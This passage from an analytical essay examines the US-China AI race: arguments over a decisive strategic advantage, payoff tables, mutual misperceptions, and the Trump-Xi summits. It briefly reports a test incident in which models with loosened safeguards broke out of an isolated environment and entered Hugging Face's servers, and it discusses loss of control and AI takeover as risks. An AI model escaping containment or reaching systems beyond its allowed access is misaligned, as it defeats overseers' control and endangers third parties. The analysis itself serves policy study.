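The largest prize under discussion is a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination". The argument that AI could give one country such a lead has four premises.

1. AI will become able to do AI research by itself, and progress will speed up sharply.
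2. The leader will turn its better AI into better weapons before its rivals catch up.
3. These weapons will overcome every defence, including the threat of nuclear retaliation.
4. The leader will keep control of its AI, and its rivals will fail to stop it in time.

For the first premise, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imagines an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and whose owner makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year, and the leader might stay ahead for years or indefinitely.

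In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner supports the second premise with the example of the Gulf War. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in troops or tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade.

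At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years could be decisive, because it is worth 20 to 30 years of technology. But a six-month lead is worth only five years. Progress would have to be even faster for a lead of months to be decisive, and Aschenbrenner thinks it might be. In a rapid "intelligence explosion", where AI keeps improving itself, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far better than humans.

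The third premise is needed because a country with nuclear weapons can threaten terrible damage even if it would lose the war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Aschenbrenner adds swarms of tiny drones that disable an enemy's weapons before it can fire them. He considers such a breakthrough likely, while Hendrycks and colleagues call it only possible. The breakthrough would have to be nearly perfect, because if a country had 600 warheads and its attacker could stop 99% of them, six would still get through.

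The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who thinks each is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of a decisive lead at only 24%. A 24% chance of a rival gaining such a lead is still frightening, so doubts about the argument reduce but don't eliminate the value of winning.

### How long would a lead last?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead to dominate their rivals. They picture progress in AI as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but might not dominate one at level 29. Followers can also catch up cheaply, by training their models on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. The paper cites a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies were at level two or three in 2025. Only level five would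 keep out a determined, well-resourced state.

Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular chatbot ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. These numbers are now old, and they are a poor guide to how many months separated the two. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, and the leading American companies had stronger models that they had not released. So leads seem to last months rather than years, but China has not caught up, although the trend in 2024 might have suggested it would.

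People who expect a lead to be decisive can reasonably reply that a six-month lead has mattered little so far because six months of progress has given little advantage. If AI research became ten times faster, six months would bring five years of progress at the old pace, and past leads would be a poor guide to the value of future ones. Abiri partly concedes this, accepting that giving up safety rules might be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

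The possibility of theft is a harder objection to answer. Aschenbrenner agrees that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished AGI, and he describes infiltrating American laboratories as trivially easy. He concludes that the laboratories must become much more secure. His argument therefore shows that a lead could be decisive if the United States protected it, not that whoever is ahead today will win.

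In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned how large a jump in productivity a team would need to gain a decisive advantage. If a team with a budget of $1 billion became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion, a modest share of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A developer that spends $100 billion would have to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same $10 trillion.

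Some people think a decisive lead is possible even without a sudden jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued for this by analogy with historical cases. He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A few months later he decided that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed" and set out an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The case for a decisive lead is much stronger if progress is sudden.

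Abiri also doubts that dropping safety rules speeds up development much. As evidence that China does restrain its companies, he notes that regulators delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months for a security assessment. But this example also weakens his case, because if leads last only months, a six-month delay could erase a whole lead. Abiri could answer that losing such a short lead matters little, and he would be right unless progress was about to accelerate.

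### Would the winner be better off?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and determined to survive. They argue that, on these same assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war. A government that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war.

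- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might keep its project secret. But the project would need huge amounts of computing equipment and electricity, which are hard to hide.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. But then the race would be very close, and neither side would have time to be careful.

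Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to make it more likely that a crisis over Taiwan would turn into a war.

A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. An AI that could defeat every other country's army could also defeat its own country's. It would probably have improved very suddenly, since gradual progress would have given rivals time to respond, and sudden improvement would leave little time to develop ways to control it. Even if the country could control the AI, the few people in charge of it could overpower the country's institutions. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that some Americans want to protect by winning the race.

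Hendrycks and colleagues also think the advantage of winning could be enormous and that nobody should try to gain it. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close, and they want governments to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, like the threat of nuclear retaliation. They doubt that a voluntary pause would work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody can yet verify that the other side has stopped.

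Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He expects any treaty to collapse because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, so each side would be tempted to break out of it first. He thinks safety depends on a large American lead, because the United States could stop for six months to fix a problem if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. Katzke and Futerman answer that breaking out is tempting only if winning is better than joint restraint, which the dangers of war, lost control and tyranny make doubtful.

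Whether Katzke and Futerman are right depends on how large these dangers are. In their illustration of the game, each side gets 10 if both show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. By the formula for the trust threshold, each side should show restraint if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. They therefore argue that verification doesn't have to be close to perfect.

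In another of their examples, however, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. To prefer restraint, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build. If war and tyranny added 15 percentage points to the 10% risk from building, the total would be 25%, and restraint would be better despite the 20% chance that China would build. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate any of these probabilities, so they show that someone who believes in a decisive advantage may still have good reason to favor restraint, but not that everyone who believes in it does.

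Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the advantage of winning and also warn about the danger. They start with the game as advocates of racing see it, then revise the payoffs in three steps. Only the order of the numbers in each row matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both restrain | Races alone | Both race | Restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A joint race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
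| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation makes joint restraint more valuable | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision makes a race more tragic, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second makes racing alone only as good as joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would race. Only the last revision produces a stag hunt. Their conclusion therefore depends as much on what cooperation could achieve as on doubts about the advantage of winning.

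Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached this conclusion more directly. The catastrophes they list include AI takeover, misuse and preventive war, which also threaten a country that races alone. If that danger makes racing alone worth less than 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, even if the winner could dominate the world. They also point out that learning to make an AI do what its users intend would deal with only one of their five catastrophic risks, so the winner could have a decisive advantage and still be unable to use it safely.

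### How quickly does better AI turn into benefits?

So far the dispute has been about weapons and power, but most of what companies and governments hope to gain from AI is more ordinary, such as cheaper software, new medicines and economic growth. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adapt much more slowly. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but the drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform such processes and consider AI transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared it to electricity and the internet.

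If they are right, a short lead in AI is worth less than it seems. Suppose one country can design a new drug six months before another, but testing and approval take eight years in both. The leader's patients get the drug after eight years and the follower's after eight and a half. A country that cut testing and approval to five years would gain far more than one that won the race to build the AI. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case the follower may not have to build its own model.

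Something similar could happen inside a software company. Suppose AI lets its programmers write twice as much code, but people still have to review it, decide which products to release and persuade customers to use them. If none of that gets faster, the company may release only a little more software.

A company that judged AI's value by the amount of code it produced would therefore overestimate that value. But these bottlenecks are only a weak argument against a decisive lead. An AI company can use extra code to build its next model even if nobody downloads that code, and a cyberattack doesn't need to go through anything like a clinical trial. Slow-moving organisations may limit economic gains from AI for years but limit military gains much less.

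It is also uncertain how soon AI will be able to run its own research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve. Those results would strengthen or weaken the first premise of the case for a decisive lead, depending on whether the agents do better.

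### Who gains from being first?

A developer can be right about its own gain from winning even if society gains very little. Suppose two companies are about to launch equally good products a month apart, and whichever launches first will keep the market and earn $20 billion a year in profits for five years. Being first is worth $100 billion to the company. If customers value the product at $60 billion a year, society gains only about $5 billion from having it a month earlier. The rest of the $100 billion is money that the competitor would otherwise have earned. The company is not overestimating its gain, so correcting its beliefs would not slow it down.

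Conversely, if competitors quickly copy a new model and prices fall, customers get most of the benefit and the company that paid to develop the model gets little. AI could then be worth far more to society than to its developers, even if being first is worth very little to anyone. Talk of AI's total economic value mixes the value to society, the value to developers and the value of being first, so it is a poor guide to how hard a company has reason to race.

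For governments, the difference is greatest when the prize is military dominance, because the winner gains mostly at the loser's expense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore separate whether racing serves a nation's interests from whether it is morally right. Someone who gives equal weight to people everywhere should want the United States to win only if an American victory would be much better for the world than the alternatives. Many Americans believe it would be, but that depends on how each government would use its power, which cannot be settled by forecasting AI's capabilities.

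A company would also find it hard to keep a decisive advantage for itself. Christiano thought an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized by a government than to start taking the world's resources without serious consequences. Chief executives who think they are competing for control of the future may therefore overestimate what they themselves would gain by winning, even if they are right about what AI can do.

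### Errors, disagreements and values

Existing evidence is enough to show that some beliefs about the benefits of winning are mistaken. A company that expects competitors to need several years to match its newest model ignores how quickly they have caught up before. An official who assumes that doubling the amount of code doubles the amount of useful software overlooks the work of reviewing and releasing it. Some combinations of beliefs are inconsistent whatever the facts are, such as believing that an AI could defeat every army on Earth but that losing control of it would be a minor problem. Rivals could correct many of these errors by sharing data on how long past leads lasted and how much they earned from them, and a company could also check its own records.

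Other beliefs may turn out to be wrong, but nobody can show it yet. Examples are that AI research will become ten times faster and that nuclear deterrence will not survive superintelligence. Two governments that exchanged honest estimates on these questions might still disagree, but each would learn what the other expected. That would correct any second-order misperception, even if the first-order question stayed open. The exchange might also make them more alarmed, because a government that had never taken the possibility of a decisive lead seriously could change its mind on learning that a well-informed rival did.

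People who agree on every fact can also value winning differently. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. An official who thinks living under a rival's domination would be almost as bad as extinction has more reason to race than one who thinks extinction would be far worse. More data about AI would not resolve this disagreement. Through disclosure, a rival could only learn which view an official held, and that might not reassure it.

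## Do AI companies and governments misread each other?

Plous studied misperception in the nuclear arms race by surveying American senators about their preferences. The equivalent for AI would be to ask the people in charge of it in both countries to rank joint restraint, a joint race and the two outcomes in which only one side holds back, and then to guess how their rivals would rank them. Speeches, interviews, party journals and summit records are weaker evidence. They have no sample size, and the people who produced them knew rivals would read them. But they show what each side tells the other, which researchers can compare with what each side does.

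### Two chief executives in Davos

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The forum's transcript shows that they largely agreed about AI's importance but disagreed about how soon it would reach human-level abilities. Amodei thought his earlier forecast, that AI would match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, would turn out to be roughly right. Hassabis still saw a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) quoted him at the forum as saying that existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

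Beddoes also asked whether AI would start to improve itself and let the winner take all, or whether followers could still catch up. Beliefs about the winner's advantage matter most in the models. Hassabis replied that AI would definitely not be a normal technology, but that nobody knew whether self-improvement would work without people. He expected it to go faster in coding and mathematics than in fields that depend on experiments or hardware. His answer was much weaker than a prediction that whoever comes first will win everything.

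Hassabis then said that "a bit of a slightly slower pace" might be good, to give society time to adapt, but that it would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline and wished they had five to ten years. When Beddoes pointed out that Amodei could slow down, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement with them. He proposed that the US stop selling advanced chips to China. He said the race would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out.

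Amodei trusted Google DeepMind to slow down with him but did not expect a workable deal with China. He might have meant that Chinese leaders would cheat, or only that nobody could check whether they had. Better verification would make checking possible, but it would stop them from cheating only if cheating was no longer worthwhile for them.

If the two men were sincere, their remarks rule out only deadlock. A company could wish that everyone would slow down in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The remarks do not show which game the companies are in, because they do not show what either company would do if it were certain that its rivals had already slowed down.

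The conversation is also a small test of whether mutual misperception keeps companies racing. Each man heard the other state his preference in public, which is about as close to common knowledge as two competitors usually get. If their doubts about each other had been the main obstacle, the conversation should have removed it. But in September Amodei was still calling for a slower pace, this time with a proposal to "pace the frontier". According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, which was rare. Either the main obstacle was somebody else, such as China or a company that had not agreed, or the executives were less willing to slow down than they sounded.

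### What the companies do

Both companies were moving quickly when their leaders spoke. Hassabis said that Google DeepMind had regained a startup's intensity and was putting its models into products faster and faster. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold each year, from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025, and Beddoes mentioned that the company was raising money at an extraordinary valuation. Hassabis spoke of the self-improvement loop "that we're all working on" and said it carried risks. Amodei expected this loop to bring AGI sooner, although he wished AGI would take longer.

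A company that races reluctantly and one that races eagerly would both hire, raise money and release models as fast as they could, so moving fast doesn't prove that a company's stated reluctance is hypocritical. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to see a company give up something that an eager racer would keep.

Amodei's opposition to selling advanced chips to China doesn't pass this test, because an executive who cared only about beating Chinese companies would recommend the same policy. If the United States stopped the sales, the chipmaker Nvidia would lose revenue and Chinese developers would lose computing power, but Anthropic would lose nothing obvious and would face weaker competition. Amodei may well be sincere, and he compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

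Executives also have reasons to exaggerate. An executive who is raising money benefits if investors think AI will be enormously valuable and arrive soon, while one who fears regulation or public anger benefits from seeming willing to slow down. Amodei's warnings about unemployment and loss of control are harder to explain this way, since they could attract rules that a company might want to avoid. But as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out, a company may sincerely want rules that bind all its competitors. Outsiders therefore can't tell from companies' statements or spending how they truly rank the outcomes, and competitors may not be able to either.

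### What the American government wants

The first of the "Top Priorities" on the White House website is "Lead the World in AI". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), President Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has also used the language of a race. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment".

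But a government can want to lead in AI without believing that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. In Davos, Beddoes described the administration's approach as going as fast as possible while selling chips to China to tie Chinese companies to American suppliers. That would make sense if AI resembled telecommunications, where the country whose equipment everybody uses gains money and influence. It would be a strange policy for a government that held that belief and expected superintelligence within two years, because the chips would help China compete.

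American policy has not been consistent, either. The United States imposed new curbs on AI chips before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the curbs as a threat to the two countries' improved relations. A Chinese analyst could reasonably read the sales as a plan to make China dependent and the curbs as a plan to hold it back. The analyst could also reasonably see the change from one to the other as a sign that American officials disagree about what AI is worth.

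### What the Chinese government wants

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 is mostly about putting AI to use. In *What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger* (Red Flag Manuscripts, 2026), Yang Jianlei quotes the plan's aim of expanding "AI+", a programme to bring AI into industry, services and government. Yang describes AI as a new tool of production and warns that treating it as a mysterious form of "digital life" could lead to strategic mistakes. Similarly, People's Daily Online's *The intelligent economy* (2026) illustrates the benefits of AI with smart vehicles, factory robots and driverless mining trucks.

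In July 2026, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Qiushi's *Let the Swift Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, says that AI development stagnates without speed and is reckless without stability. It recommends clear rules partly because they give companies the confidence to invest, and it treats safety as a help to development rather than a reason to delay it.

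Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, concludes that the United States is running a sprint and China a marathon. He thinks the Trump administration, encouraged by large technology companies, is concentrating on reaching superintelligence first. If he is right, American officials who think China is sprinting too have a harmful second-order misperception, because they would be rushing to stay ahead of a country that is not sprinting.

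A good deal of evidence counts against so simple a contrast. Yang also wants China to lead. He complains that Chinese researchers have been better at improving other people's ideas than at finding their own, and calls the move from "following" to "leading" the key problem to solve. He also admits that China still depends on foreign suppliers for its best training chips. The emphasis on applications may therefore be partly a necessity, since a country that cannot buy enough chips to win in the short term has reason to say that the long term matters more.

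Chinese laboratories are also working on self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The post also gives one observer's impression, not a survey result, that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AI as capable as people, but not yet in AI far beyond them. If this is correct, the laboratories are pursuing a technology that could lead to superintelligence without expecting the benefits or dangers that many Americans expect from it.

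Another argument for the marathon view is that Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which would be odd if they hoped to dominate the world by keeping their technology secret. Qiushi's *Working Together to Build a Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents open models as a way for poorer countries to advance. But a company that is behind gives up less by publishing its model than the leader would, and it gains users. The same commentary promotes Chinese models' position near the top of the weekly usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Openness is therefore decent evidence that the companies do not currently expect to win through secrecy, but weak evidence about what they would do if they took the lead.

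### A warning in the party's journal

Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It describes signs that the most advanced models are already escaping human constraints. It also says that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy whom jacquesthibs cites, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

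It is uncertain how much the article reveals about Chinese leaders. The Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view. The warning also comes at the end of a list of dangers that includes deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict. But the idea had already appeared in the party's press in January, when the People's Daily published *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between Peng Fei, one of the newspaper's commentators, and Zeng Yi, who heads an institute for AI safety in Beijing.

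The article does not propose slowing down. Qiushi's *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), which republished its recommendations, calls for keeping AI under human control and setting safety limits that nobody may cross. It also calls for giving industry reasonable room to experiment and letting each country choose its own rules. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had taken much the same position in September, when they rejected American calls to slow development.

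So Chinese leaders could fear losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down. Rapley's explanation is that Chinese systems are not about to start improving themselves, so officials in Beijing see runaway AI as an American problem that Americans can solve by stopping. Another likely reason is that the United States would keep its lead if both countries froze development today. Delay would also likely deter a government that wants AI for its factories and hospitals, because it would have to wait longer for those benefits whichever country was ahead.

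China might not agree to a pause even if it is not sprinting towards superintelligence, and American optimists could miss this. Suppose China resembles a state in Roussel and colleagues' model that values the winner's advantage at 0.7 and puts the harm from losing control at 1.2. If it were as capable as the United States, it would pause only if it were about 73% sure that the United States would pause too. So a government that puts only a moderate value on winning would still race against one that talked constantly about victory.

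### What each side thinks the other wants

Several Chinese publications give a fairly clear picture of American intentions. The November commentary on open-source AI accuses unnamed countries of "technological hegemony" and of trying to monopolise chips, data and computing power, and criticises companies that exclude users by region. In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan blames successive export controls and exclusive clubs for a continuing fall in trust between the great powers, and says this has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

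A second Chinese belief is that Americans neglect safety. *Who Takes the Blame for AI That May Get Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) illustrates it with an accident at OpenAI in July. The company had loosened two models' safety restrictions to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they looked for material about the test. Zhong takes this as proof that a government that leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety risks letting AI get out of control.

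American warnings don't seem to have changed this. In September, after a week of talk in Silicon Valley about AI destroying humanity, Chinese officials dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI that weekend, but many of the dangers he described come from people. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his fear that hostile forces could use AI to attack China's political system and ideology and to expose weaknesses in critical systems.

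Chinese readers have some reason to doubt the motives behind American calls for restraint. Amodei, the best-known advocate of a slower pace, also wants to cut off China's supply of advanced chips, which he presents as a way to gain time for safety. A Chinese official who already believes that Americans want to monopolise AI may see this as a request that China stop while the United States makes sure it cannot start again. No survey or interview cited here shows that Chinese leaders reason this way, but the accusations in *Qiushi* give reason to expect it.

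The American view is that China is a rival that is close behind and will not stop. Amodei's remark about adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace is typical. The table compares the main beliefs on each side with the public evidence.

| Belief | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Americans: China is racing to superintelligence | Zhipu's plan for a self-training model; Yang's wish to lead | The five-year plan's emphasis on using AI throughout the economy |
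| Americans: China will not slow down | Chinese officials' rejection of a slowdown in September | Xi's calls for joint work on safety and human control |
| Chinese: the United States wants to monopolise AI | Chip controls; Trump's emphasis on beating China | American sales of chips to China |
| Chinese: Americans neglect safety | The accident at OpenAI; Trump's opposition to global rules | American efforts to set up a channel for AI incidents; executives' support for a slower pace |

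The first and last beliefs are the most likely to be exaggerated. Chinese companies are working towards self-improving AI, but there is little public sign that the Chinese government values being first to superintelligence as highly as some Americans do. American regulation is light, but heads of American companies are among those who warn most loudly about losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers, so each side may be underestimating how much the other worries.

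The second belief is harder to judge. American officials would be right to expect China to refuse if they simply asked it to slow down. But a state in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma would refuse that request and might still accept an enforceable agreement that also binds its rival.

### How the language of a race feeds itself

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares statements about DeepSeek's R1 model by the American government and Chinese state media with discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek had trained the model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under American export controls.

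| Group | What the chip meant to it |
|---|---|
| American officials | A bottleneck that had leaked |
| Chinese state media | A blockade that had failed |
| Reddit users | A reason to worry about Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu users | A sign that China still depended on Nvidia's software |

The official reactions to DeepSeek's success show how a misperception can persist despite new evidence, since neither side had to revise its view of what the other wanted. A committee of the House of Representatives asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore, and DeepSeek's success became a reason for tighter controls. Chinese state media called the controls an attempt to strangle the country's industry, and the same success was taken as proof that China should rely on itself. If DeepSeek had failed, Americans could have said that the controls were working, and Chinese writers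 could have said that the controls were doing harm.

Liu and Widder also argue that talk of a race helps produce the evidence for one. Governments use it to justify spending and restrictions, and the new data centres and controls then serve as proof that a race is on. Their study covers public language in the months after one release, and online enthusiasts do not represent either population, let alone its leaders. Still, it usefully shows that engineers on Zhihu, who cheered DeepSeek, were more sober about China's independence than the state media were.

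In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the rhetoric of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could discourage caution and dialogue and help start a real one. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence was thin. Both papers are analyses of what people say and do in public, so they cannot show what Chinese leaders believe in private.

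The same argument also appears in the Chinese state press. In Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná writes that if each side assumes any restraint will let the other move ahead, speeding up looks rational to both. He argues that American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, and that Chinese progress then convinces Americans they need more restrictions. He illustrates the rhetoric with OpenAI's description of AI as a race that the United States "can and must win". A Chinese state magazine has an obvious interest in blaming American restrictions, but Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real and thinks AI has become too important for the competition to soften.

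### Two summits, two accounts

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. The US government's account of the September meeting is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Berkowitz summarises its terms on AI. The Chinese government's account is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two accounts agree on the substance but use different names for the technology.

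| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next in November |
| Emergencies | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names may be trivial, since "super intelligence" is Trump's new word for AI in general and the Chinese side may have seen no need to adopt it in print. But it could also lead to misunderstanding. An American who reads that China has agreed to talk about superintelligence may conclude that Chinese leaders now share Silicon Valley's view of what is coming, when they may have agreed only to talk about AI. A Chinese official who hears Trump call all AI "super intelligence" may greatly overestimate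 the power of what the United States is racing to build.

Berkowitz points out that the American terms don't make clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government has said publicly whether the other should expect a call after an accident like the one at OpenAI. An early call might reassure the other side, which might otherwise take silence for concealment.

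The accounts of the November meeting differ more. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. The article has no other sentence about AI, and the remarks it attributes to Trump do not mention AI. The next day, Trump told reporters that the two leaders "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. Jacquesthibs, who reports both remarks, notes that the Chinese record gives little more detail.

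Trump had also told the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is consistent with his support for joint guardrails, since a government may accept limits that bind its main rival but reject limits written by everyone else. Still, Chinese officials must guess whether the guardrails would restrict what the United States cares about most.

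At the meetings, both governments were willing to say that AI carries risks they should discuss, which rules out the crudest belief each could hold about the other, that it sees no danger at all. But none of the published terms limits how fast either country develops AI. Neither leader said publicly how much he valued being first, or whether he would give it up if the other did, and those beliefs determine which game the two countries are in.

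### When distrust is justified

Much of the distrust comes from conflicting interests rather than misunderstanding. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug between the two presidents, but also large unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. More information would not resolve those disputes, because both sides already understand that Chinese companies want advanced chips and the American government wants to decide who gets them. At the same meeting, Xi warned the United States to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan.

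Each side's worst fears are about things the other might really do if it had the means. Amodei told the audience in Davos that he was worried about what the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments might do with powerful AI. Chen worries about foreign use of AI against the party's hold on power. A frank exchange of views could confirm these fears. Kydd's point that mistrust can be rational applies here, and someone who blames the whole problem on bad communication is probably misreading both governments.

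But states in a real conflict over who leads may still be able to agree on restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that badly want to win can still pause if they are frightened enough of losing control and trust each other enough. Disputes over chips and Taiwan are good evidence that both governments value an advantage over the other, but poor evidence of how either would weigh that advantage against a disaster that hurt both.

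*Qiushi* suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust through projects that produce visible results. These projects would give officials from both countries practice in working together, but they would reveal much less about whether either country would accept limits on its most advanced AI, because a government determined to win the race could share weather forecasts while giving up almost nothing.

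## What do experiments show about beliefs and racing?

Experimenters set the payoffs, so they can study the link between beliefs and racing more directly than observers of real companies and governments can. Two studies from 2026 used the same simple AI race, one with people and the other with language models.

### A race between strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research, and 340 finished. Participants raced in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and risk.

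Unsafe development moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of one. It also earned more in the round, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

A winner that had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

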